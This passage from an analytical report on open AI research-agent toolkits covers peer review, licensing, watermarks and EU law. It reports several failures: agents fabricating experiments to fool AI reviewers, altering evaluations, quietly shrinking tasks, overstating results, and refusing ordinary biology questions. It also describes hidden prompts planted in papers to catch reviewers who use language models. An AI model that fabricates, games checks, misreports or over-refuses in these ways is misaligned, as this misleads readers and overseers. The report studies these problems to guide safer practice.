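This weakness matters more because so many of the results are null. Publishing failures can save others from repeating them, but rejecting an idea after a test that was too small may discourage others from pursuing something that works.

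### The comparison with 202 human preprints

The experiment's leaders also compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints on similar subjects from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and scored them out of ten. iXBT's *Almost a Thousand AI Agents Created a Scientific Community in Three Months* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average scores.

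| Criterion | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) accordingly reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans, but the scores cannot support a claim that broad.

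The judges saw only text, so they could score how rigorous an experiment sounded but not whether the code matched its description. All 21 text-only judge configurations that the experiment's leaders tried failed a basic check with scrambled text, presumably because they did not mark it down enough. The score of 9.32 for matching claims to evidence is also hard to reconcile with the 68% of null-result abstracts that contained overstated claims. The two figures cover different sets of studies, but a large part of the agents' output had a fault that should have lowered that score.

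An older Gemini model was also by far the most generous reviewer at Agents4Science, although a generous reviewer does not necessarily favour either group. Agents' papers may have an advantage in style because they describe every setting and check at length, which a language model may wrongly score as rigour. The experiment's leaders could have tested this by giving human experts a sample of the same papers and their code.

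In a second comparison, the experiment's leaders examined novelty more directly. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, or how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The leaders compared the 125 main agent studies on it with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted.

| Share of papers that | Agents' studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
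| proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The agents mostly diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. The gap between their studies and the human papers is wide, but the comparison favours the human papers because conferences select for new methods and nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. A fairer comparison would include papers that the conferences rejected.

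The shared server also did not lead the agents to build on each other's work as AgentRxiv's developers had hoped. Random citing would have produced citation chains at least as long. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. It is obvious which earlier result to build on when all agents pursue a higher score on one benchmark, as AgentRxiv's did, but not in open-ended research.

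### One laboratory's procedure

The agents' overall lead over the human preprints came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating studies. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not statistically significant.

All 35 laboratories used the same server and could read the same papers. If access to agents and shared results were enough to produce the advantage, more laboratories should have had it. This suggests that how a laboratory organises its agents matters more than whether it has them.

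The experiment did not assign procedures at random, however, and the first laboratory differed in other ways. It had been running the longest, and it did replications, which are easier to do rigorously because they start with a defined claim and a known method. Replications also naturally sound careful to a judge, and they are not supposed to be novel. A better test would give two groups of laboratories the same topics and models, but give only one group the replication procedure.

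*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories, reports similar results. Scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers, and nine AI agents tried to carry them out. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the resulting 135 papers, and none of them met all the scientists' criteria, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). The researchers attribute the failures to lenient checking, a reluctance to abandon failing approaches, and agents that reduced the scope of the task without saying so. Longer runs did not reliably produce better papers.

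Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. If the two counts use the same standard, those three wrote all 21 sound papers, an average of seven out of 15 each. The choice of agent therefore mattered a great deal too, and good procedure may depend partly on the agent.

A published pipeline could do some good by including replication and code checks in every run. The benefit would depend on users keeping those steps, even though they make each paper slower and more expensive to produce.

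### Fabricated papers and machine reviewers

The agents in these experiments were mostly trying to do real research. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that set out to deceive. The agent wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place, and three OpenAI models reviewed them. In the most successful condition, the reviewers accepted 82% of the fabricated papers.

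The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. As in the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the criticism did not have to affect the outcome. When Jiang and colleagues explicitly asked the models to detect fabricated papers, the models did little better than chance.

The 82% figure is the highest of several, and newer models may be harder to fool. The study had no human reviewers, so it does not show how many such papers a conference would accept. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer was also lenient with bad papers that were not written to deceive it, so the weakness is not limited to fraud. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking where results came from, letting integrity concerns lower the score, and requiring human oversight.

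One of the three prizes at Agents4Science went to a paper, apparently an earlier version of this study, on whether an agent can fool AI reviewers with bad work.

### Do language models increase the number of papers?

72news.ru's *Number of Scientific Preprints Rose by a Quarter in a Year* (2026) reports an estimate by the journal *Nature* that the most popular preprint servers will receive more than 900,000 papers in 2026, 25% more than in 2025 and about twice as many as in 2022. Doubling over four years averages about 19% a year, so the estimated growth for 2026 is somewhat faster than average. The total counts some papers more than once, and the report does not attribute the increase to AI.

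Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how language models affect individual researchers' output. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 to learn how its word choice differs from people's, then looked for the same differences in later abstracts. After scientists began writing with language models, their output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background.

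These figures are probably unreliable because the study counts a scientist as a user from the first month in which the detector flags one of their abstracts. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) argues that this rule would create a rise even if language models had no effect.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher has a 50% chance of posting a paper each month, and the detector flags half of all papers at random. By definition, no month before the first flag contains a flagged paper, so only one in three of those months has a paper. After the first flag, months with flagged papers are counted too, and the rate is one in two. Output appears to rise by 50%, although the researcher has not changed.

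The critics repeated the analysis with flags unrelated to language models. They flagged papers at random or by neutral keywords, and also used only data from before ChatGPT's release. The same pattern of rising output appeared each time. The published percentages therefore cannot be taken as the size of the true effect, though that effect may not be zero.

Even a correct figure would measure help with writing, and a pipeline that does the whole study does much more than that. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a system's ability to produce papers cheaply does not show that submissions have increased. No study cited here measures how many extra submissions open toolkits have caused.

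Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing used to be associated with better papers, but that this relationship has reversed with the use of language models. This finding may matter more to reviewers, and it does not obviously depend on the disputed dates. Reviewers who used to take sophisticated prose as a rough sign of quality now have to look at the research itself, which takes longer.

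### The cost of checking a paper

Wang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy evaluation is now the main bottleneck. The costs reported in several experiments support this.

| Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Producing a paper with the thin pipeline of Zhang and colleagues | about $9 |
| One text-only review in the Journal of Agent Research | about 4 cents |
| Reading the code of three submissions to the same journal | less than 15 minutes of an agent's time |
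| Human analysis of the logs behind two agent-written papers | more than 100 hours |

The last row comes from the test by Kirgis and colleagues with two unpublished papers. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for Agent Laboratory, the analysis would cost at least $2,000 per paper, more than 200 times the price of a paper from the thin pipeline. This is an extreme case because the team wanted to understand why the agents had failed, which takes longer than an ordinary review, and because those agents had far larger budgets than the thin pipeline. The agents' style also made the reviewers' work harder. One reviewer told the team that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", according to R&D World, a trade publication.

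*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar experience. Within weeks, the researchers' own agents produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They released the output unedited, so anyone who wants to use it has to check it.

A thousand papers at $9 each cost the person who submits them $9,000. If a conference gave each paper three reviewers who spent four hours each on it, a modest assumption, volunteers would spend 12,000 hours reviewing, or about six years of full-time work.

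At the price in the table, machines could review the same thousand papers three times for about $112. But reviewers of that kind could not distinguish the corrected drafts from the broken ones, and similar reviewers let fabricated papers through. Adding more reviewers would help little if their models miss the same errors, as the agents on alphaXiv often did because many ran on the same family of models.

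Checking code is more promising. The agent editor took an average of five minutes per submission to find faults that were not apparent from the text, which it could do because every study came with runnable code and raw data. Toolkits could attach these files to every paper by default, and conferences could run simple checks before a person reads the paper. Physical experiments and analyses of large data sets would still be expensive to repeat. Code checks also cannot establish whether a question was worth asking, which was Wechsler's complaint about papers without technical faults.

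## Licences, model providers and publishers: what limits use after release

Developers can no longer supervise people who have downloaded their toolkit, but others can still limit what those people do with it. The copyright owner can enforce a licence, the company that hosts the language model can refuse requests, and conferences can reject papers. In the European Union, the AI Act may also apply.

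### Sakana AI's licence

Anyone may copy, change and share the code of The AI Scientist for free, but Sakana AI's terms restrict how people use it. According to Hoang Yell's *AI Scientist-v2*, a software developer's guide to version 2, the code comes with a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License". Anyone who publishes the system's output must disclose that an AI wrote it.

For The Agentic Scientist, Lange and colleagues also ask for disclosure, but in the ethics section of their paper. Such a request has no legal force unless the code's licence repeats it.

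Sakana AI adapted its licence from the *Responsible AI Source Code License*, which several projects have modified. One modified version shows what these terms can contain, although Sakana AI's wording may differ. Under that version, users must include the full licence with any copy they pass on, avoid the prohibited uses it lists, and hold their own users to the same restrictions. If someone breaks these rules, the copyright owner may end the licence, disable the software and demand that the user destroy every copy. The owner may also post a notice of the violation on its website for ten years. The wording set for this notice names the "Licensor", meaning the copyright owner, as the violator, apparently because of a drafting error.

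These remedies are strong, but only the copyright owner can use them. A conference that receives an undisclosed paper can complain to Sakana AI but can't enforce the licence itself. To act on the complaint, the company would have to establish that the paper came from its code, and a finished PDF may contain no trace of it. Copyright also protects the code but not the method, so a user could give a coding agent the published description of The AI Scientist and ask for a new pipeline, which the licence would not cover.

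Agent Laboratory uses the MIT licence. Users must keep the copyright notice in copies of the code, but they may use the software for any purpose and need not disclose that it wrote a paper. TinyScientist's developers ask that nobody publish its papers without human verification, but the request is in an ethics statement, so it is no more binding than the one from Lange and colleagues.

Software lawyers and programmers have not settled whether a licence can require users to label model output and still count as open source. In *Notice requirement for model output*, a thread on the License-review mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, Josh Berkus compared this requirement to older clauses that made users advertise a program's contributors. He noted that a label on model output is different because it warns readers about the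 content, and he expected labelling clauses to become popular. But the practical difference between the licences may be small. Most conferences already expect disclosure, so the clause serves as a reminder to honest users, and dishonest users are unlikely to be caught through the licence.

### What a watermark can show

Sakana AI watermarks all the papers it generates and recommends that others do the same. If the mark is a visible label, users can remove it as easily as they can remove TinyScientist's.

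The presence of a label is therefore much more informative than its absence. Suppose, for illustration, that a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which pipelines wrote 100, and 80 of those still carry the label. An editor can identify those 80 at once. The remaining 920 include 20 machine-written papers (about 2%) whose authors chose to hide their origin. Whatever the real numbers are, labels will always miss the people who most need checking.

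Another kind of watermark slightly changes which words the model selects, leaving a pattern that a detector can find later. A toolkit normally can't add this watermark to text from a hosted model, because the provider's servers select the words. With an open-weight model, the user runs the program that selects the words and can turn the watermark off. Asking a second model to rewrite the paper may also erase the watermark.

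Neither kind of watermark shows how much a person contributed or checked. The Error Diffusion paper accepted by ALIFE 2026 came partly from a pipeline, but its human authors verified the code and every reference. An unedited paper from the same pipeline could have the same label. A statement of who checked which claims would be more useful to a reviewer.

### What a model provider can refuse

A company that hosts a language model can suspend accounts, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run separate filters on the input and output. It can also examine everything an account has sent over days or weeks, which matters most for pipelines because they spread a project over many requests.

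But a provider can examine only what it receives, and pipelines often use several companies' models. In Yell's example commands for version 2, one OpenAI model generates the ideas, another writes the paper and a third reviews it, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs the experiments by default. OpenAI would see the idea and the paper, and Anthropic would see most of the work in between. Users combine models for their different strengths, but neither company can then easily judge the whole project.

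The rules also depend on which model the user chooses. CAIS's *License and Usage Terms*, the documentation of another research toolkit under the MIT licence, says users must comply with each model provider's own terms. The toolkit's developers do not enforce those terms, and a user who dislikes one provider's rules can switch to another provider.

Users who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid these limits, but many will instead rent access from a hosting company, which can apply its own filters. Those filters are a weaker limit, because users can switch hosts or download the model.

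A provider's strict filters can also drive away legitimate users. Claude refused some ordinary biology questions in the ToolUniverse test, and a researcher who meets many such refusals has a good reason to switch to an open-weight model.

### How far open models lag behind

How much the safeguards on hosted models limit misuse depends on how much better those models are than ones anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the same gap holds for research tasks, someone who uses an open model to avoid a provider's safeguards gives up about four months of progress.

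But a single figure for general ability may not apply to a particular research task. Lange and colleagues ran The Agentic Scientist with closed models and with open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. The gap between the two kinds of model varied greatly.

| Task for the pipeline | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Improve how a language model learns mathematics | Claude Opus 4.7 made large gains; GPT-5.6 Sol was held back because it never tuned the settings | Kimi K3 scored about as high as Claude, with 75% lower model fees |
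| Improve a method for recalling one of several facts from a long text | Claude Opus 5 reached 98% accuracy, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the maximum | DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed below 50% |
| Design an optimisation method | Claude Opus 5 was one of the two best | DeepSeek V4 Flash was the other; Kimi K3 made the smallest gain |

On the first and third tasks, a user would have lost little or nothing by choosing the best open-weight model, but on the second, that model was far behind. These comparisons are rough. The mathematics task had only three runs per agent and used an older Claude model than the other two tasks, and Kimi's result on it excludes the programs that had altered the evaluation. Each model also worked through a different coding agent, although earlier tests of the same system suggest that the model matters more than the agent.

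The four-month estimate is also limited to the best open models, which may need several expensive graphics processors to run, so not everyone who can download one can use it at full strength. The lag may shrink or grow with the next release. The estimate does not measure the ability to do dangerous research. An open model could match a closed one on general tests but do worse on questions about laboratory methods, or it could do just as well on them and refuse less often.

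A developer may decide that a toolkit is safe to release because it works well only with closed models, whose providers can block misuse. On Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, that could stop being true within a few months, even if nobody changes the toolkit.

### Rules at conferences and preprint servers

A machine-written paper has little professional value until somebody publishes it, whatever the licence and the model provider allow. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that the main conference has "strict rules" against purely AI-written papers. Authors who use AI must state how they used it. Sui expects AI-written papers to "make things much worse" for a review system already under pressure.

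The preprint server arXiv allows AI assistance but does not accept a language model as an author. Under its 2023 policy, human authors are responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and should report significant use of AI tools. In October 2025, its computer science section also stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because language models had made them very easy to write and volunteer moderators could not keep up. This change does not affect pipelines that produce papers on new experiments.

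A ban on purely AI-written papers gives authors a reason to exaggerate their own part, and it requires the conference to find out how much a person contributed, which it usually can't do. Holding people responsible for the content avoids this problem, because an invented reference is a fault whoever wrote it, and an editor can check whether the reference exists.

Conferences have had some success in enforcing rules on reviews. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, asked one group of its 2026 reviewers not to use language models. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into its review. In March 2026 they rejected nearly 500 papers linked to reviewers who had broken the rule. The method works well against people who paste a whole paper into a chatbot, but a reviewer who knows about it can remove the hidden text first. It also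 does not detect machine-written papers.

Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the study of Agent Laboratory and version 2 with Luo, has proposed in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind AI research. In Shah and Luo's study, an auditing model was much better at finding faults when it had these files. Open toolkits would make such audits easier. If most authors used a few known pipelines, a conference could write a program that reads their standard log files and lists every experiment left out of the paper.

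However, a log from the author's own computer is only as trustworthy as the author, because someone who can edit the toolkit can also edit its record of failed experiments. Rerunning the code is a stronger check because a false result should not reappear, but it cannot reveal experiments that the author deleted. An audit would therefore find many honest mistakes and some careless fraud, but it would be less effective against someone who prepared for it.

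### The European Union's AI Act

Two exemptions in the AI Act could apply to a research toolkit. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(12) excludes systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they involve prohibited practices or high-risk uses, or fall under certain transparency duties.

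The research exemption appears to fit a pipeline that only plans, runs and writes up experiments. The word "sole" makes it harder to apply to tools with other uses. ToolUniverse can help a scientist study a gene, but a company could use the same tools to develop a drug for sale, and a general coding agent has many purposes besides research. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, other AI systems remain covered even when someone uses them for research. A general toolkit therefore has a stronger claim to the exemption if its developers design and describe it for research alone.

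The open-source exemption may apply if the research exemption does not. The recitals describe a free and open-source licence as one that lets people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Agent Laboratory's MIT licence clearly fits this description. Sakana AI's licence fits less clearly, because it restricts some uses and requires disclosure. Developers who charge for a component or otherwise make money from it may also lose the exemption.

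Even a system with an open-source licence must meet the transparency duties in Article 50. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect its origin. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, but a pipeline that writes a whole paper does more than that. Unless the research exemption covers such a pipeline, the Act would require something like the watermark that Sakana AI adds voluntarily, though this would not make the mark any harder to remove. The duty falls on whoever supplies the system as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so it might apply to a company but not to a student who posts code as a hobby.

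People who publish generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest can have a separate duty to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An author who carefully checks a generated paper could therefore be exempt from this part of the Act but still have to disclose the use of AI under a conference's rules.

The EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems are unlikely to apply to an ordinary research pipeline. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that select job applicants or grade students, but not systems that write papers. However, someone who adapted a toolkit's automated reviewer to mark university exams could make it a high-risk system and become responsible for meeting those rules.

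The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Developers of open models are excused from some documentation but must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons. The Act therefore places most of the responsibility for dangerous research on model developers and very little on toolkit developers.

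### Arguments for open release

The best evidence for open release is what outsiders have found. Beel and colleagues found that version 1 easily approved well-known ideas, and Luo and colleagues found made-up data sets in the output of two pipelines. Both teams could run the systems without asking for permission or accepting conditions. Openness has also led to new safeguards. Other researchers built SafeScientist on TinyScientist's code, and another team extended SafeScientist.

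Closed systems are harder to judge. Eliot Cowan, a co-founder of the company behind Carl, told Undark that it has built in standards against false attribution, plagiarism and the use of sensitive data. A company that operates its own system can certainly keep such rules in place more easily than the developers of a downloadable one. The rules may work well, but outsiders have to take the company's word for how often they fail, and cannot repeat its experiments because the code is closed.

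Supporters also argue that open toolkits help laboratories with little money. Open code can help them a great deal with some questions, but for others the cost of computing remains the main obstacle. In the main evaluation of The Agentic Scientist, the most demanding task allowed four high-end graphics processors for three hours in each of 20 search rounds, or up to 240 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that is $720 before model fees. Another task needed only eight ordinary processor cores for half an hour per round, about ten hours in total. Cheap open-weight models reduce model fees, the other large expense, as Kimi did on the mathematics task.

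### Arguments for restricted or staged release

The main argument for caution is that nobody can reverse a release. If downloadable code turns out to be harmful, its developers can publish a safer version, but existing copies will keep working and users can choose the old version. The operator of a hosted service, by contrast, can change it or close it.

Sakana AI and its partners ran their workshop test responsibly, asking for permission beforehand and withdrawing the papers afterwards. Once the code was public, anyone could download it and submit papers without taking either step.

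Some of the burden also falls on people who had no say in the release. Users gain papers and developers gain attention, while reviewers spend unpaid hours on the results. Scientific American reports an estimate by Jeff Clune, a co-developer of The AI Scientist, that a paper costs around $140. Yell puts the model fees for a run of version 2 at $20 to $25. Either sum is small compared with the value of several reviewers' time. Yamada and colleagues also warn that such systems could inflate researchers' credentials, reuse other people's ideas without credit and eliminate scientific jobs. Honest scientists would bear much of that harm even if they never used a toolkit.

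A staged release could reduce some of these problems. Developers might first give access to a small group of testers, then open a hosted service, and publish the code only after measuring how the toolkit behaved. During the hosted stage, they could count how many harmless projects their safety filter blocked and how many users tried to get around it. TinyScientist had a hosted demonstration that could have served this purpose, but its developers published the code as well. A staged release would also give conferences time to prepare rules and tools before submissions rose.

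Whether delaying release is worthwhile depends mostly on how hard the software would be for others to build. Machine-learning pipelines are now easy to build, since Zhang and colleagues got complete papers from coding agents with deliberately minimal instructions. Keeping a similar toolkit private would stop hardly anyone who wanted to misuse it and would prevent outsiders from inspecting it. The case for restriction is stronger for software that gives agents a new ability, such as control of a chemistry robot, because few people could reproduce it quickly and mistakes could injure someone. Developers could publish the orchestration code immediately and hold back such a tool until others had tested it.

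### What the toolkit adds to each risk

A toolkit adds more to some of the four risks set out at the beginning than to others, a distinction missing from these arguments. Assessing how much it adds to each means separating the pipeline's contribution from what the language model could already do. The table gives a rough assessment.

| Risk | What a model or coding agent already provides | What a toolkit adds | Likely marginal risk |
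|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | Invented references, faulty code and exaggerated claims | Many automatic attempts and a finished-looking paper, but sometimes also audits | Higher or lower, depending on the design |
| Agents exceeding their limits | The ability to edit files, run programs and use the internet | Long unattended runs, parallel agents and more tools, but sometimes also a container | Moderate without isolation, low with it |
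| Dangerous research | Scientific knowledge, planning and code | Easier access to specialised tools, with filters that users can remove | Low for general pipelines, less certain for biology tools |
| Overloaded peer review | Text and experiments for a paper at low cost | Less effort per paper and the ability to produce hundreds unattended | Probably the largest, but unmeasured |

Much of the unreliability in results comes from the agent, since three agents that Zhang and colleagues ran in the same minimal pipeline differed widely in how often they produced false references. A system's design can add to the problem, for example if it tries dozens of experiments and reports the one with the best test score. Design can also reduce the problem, as in The Agentic Scientist, which rejects citations that did not come from its literature search. A bare coding agent would not normally do this. Releasing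 a toolkit with such checks could make research more reliable, provided that users leave the checks on.

An agent's ability to exceed its limits also comes mainly from the model and the permissions it has on the computer. A coding agent that can edit a time limit inside a pipeline can also edit one outside it. Toolkits mainly add longer unsupervised runs. Of the four risks, this is the easiest for developers to reduce. They can release code that runs only inside a container, and most users will have no reason to remove that requirement, since it protects their own machines.

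A general pipeline probably adds little help with dangerous research. Coding agents can already plan and run computational work, and a trial with mid-2025 chat models found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. ToolUniverse, a large collection of biology tools, is a different case because it clearly helped coding agents answer database questions. This gain does not measure danger, since it also helps people who develop treatments, and most of the databases were already public. Still, it is a reason why an assessment of such a library should test the agent with and without the tools on tasks that resemble the feared misuse. None of the tests described so far did this. If the results were worrying, the main remaining barrier would be the hosted model's safeguards, which are weak protection against anyone who can run an open-weight model.

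Toolkits may add most to the load on peer review, because even a small saving of effort matters there. A person can already produce a paper with a coding agent but has to set up each project and put the pieces together, whereas a pipeline can go through 50 ideas overnight. However, most of the papers accepted at Agents4Science were produced without a specialised research agent, and it is still unknown how many extra submissions toolkits cause.

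Conferences could ask authors which software they used and count the submissions from each toolkit. They could also limit the number of papers per author. Unlike a licence or a watermark, this limit works even if the conference cannot tell how anyone wrote a paper, although people could get around it by submitting under other names.
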